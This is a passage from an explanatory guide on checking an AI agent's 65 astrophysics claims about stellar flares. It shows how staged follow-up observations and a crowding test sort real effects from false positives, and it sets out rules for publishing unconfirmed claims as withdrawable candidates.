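Sharper images could show which star is flaring for each of the 38 remaining claims, but the team can check only 20. This example assumes the images always identify the star correctly.

If the faulty claims look as convincing as the real ones, checking the 20 claims with the highest grades is no better than checking 20 at random, and would confirm about 7 real effects.

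The team can do better by working in stages. It first checks 6 randomly chosen claims. About 2 are real, and the images show that the other 4 come from flares on neighbouring stars. The team adds this cause to its list and designs a test for it that needs no new data. It shuffles the flare rates again, this time only among stars in equally crowded fields. This shuffle destroys a real effect but preserves one caused by crowding, so a claim fails if its effect survives.

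Of the 32 claims left, about 11 are real and 21 are false. If the new test passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, 12 claims pass, 10 of them real. The team checks all 12, then uses its last 2 observations on claims that failed, in case the test is rejecting real effects.

| How the team uses 20 observations | Real effects confirmed |
|---|---|
| 20 of the original 65 claims, at random | about 5 |
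| 20 of the 38 that passed the retest, at random | about 7 |
| 6 of the 38 at random, then 12 that pass the new test and 2 that fail it | about 12 |

Starting with randomly chosen claims uses some observations on claims with poor grades and makes the team wait for the results before choosing the rest. But the team learns early whether the list is any good. If 25 of the 38 claims are false, the chance that the first 6 are all real is less than 1 in 1,000. If all 6 are real, the team can reasonably use its remaining observations on the claims with the highest grades.

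### 7. Publish with a status that can be withdrawn

The team can now give each of the agent's 65 claims a status.

| Status | Reason | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Sharper images support it | 12 |
| False positive | Sharper images show another cause | 8 |
| Candidate, doubtful | Failed the crowding test; no sharper image | 18 |
| Candidate, not reproduced | Failed the retest | 27 |

The two groups of candidates contain 45 claims, of which about 4 are real effects. The claims are worth publishing for anyone who can test them, but only if the failed test is reported with them.

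More generally, a claim should be published only as a candidate if any of these is true:

- nobody has retested it
- the retest shared an instrument, program, catalogue or set of labels that could have produced the effect
- no independent kind of measurement supports it

Without the sharper images, all 38 claims that passed the retest would have remained candidates. Even the 84% reliability in the version without a shared fault is well below the 99% that planet hunters require to validate a planet.

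*ASTRA* (2026), which describes an agent system for astrophysics, sets a stricter standard for claiming a discovery. It requires a preregistered blind test on data whose relationships the operators do not know, with the follow-up observations also specified in advance. *ASTRA* does not claim to have met this standard. The possible planet that the *Infinity Machine* agents found also remains a candidate, because a pair of eclipsing stars or a faint neighbour could still explain the dips.

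Each published claim should come with the number of hypotheses the agent tried, the data and code behind it, the date of its current status and the evidence that would change that status. If someone later finds a fault in a survey, the team can find every claim that relied on that survey. Downgraded claims should stay visible under a new label, as refuted planets now do in the NASA Exoplanet Archive.

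The team also has to decide when to downgrade a claim. The archive waits for a published refutation, as it has with Kepler-452b. The team should downgrade an agent's claim once the original evidence no longer holds, because such claims take far less work to produce than to refute. This rule will sometimes downgrade a real effect until someone finds better evidence, and somebody has to maintain the list for years. If new papers or training sets keep using downgraded claims, the labels are not reaching the people who need them.
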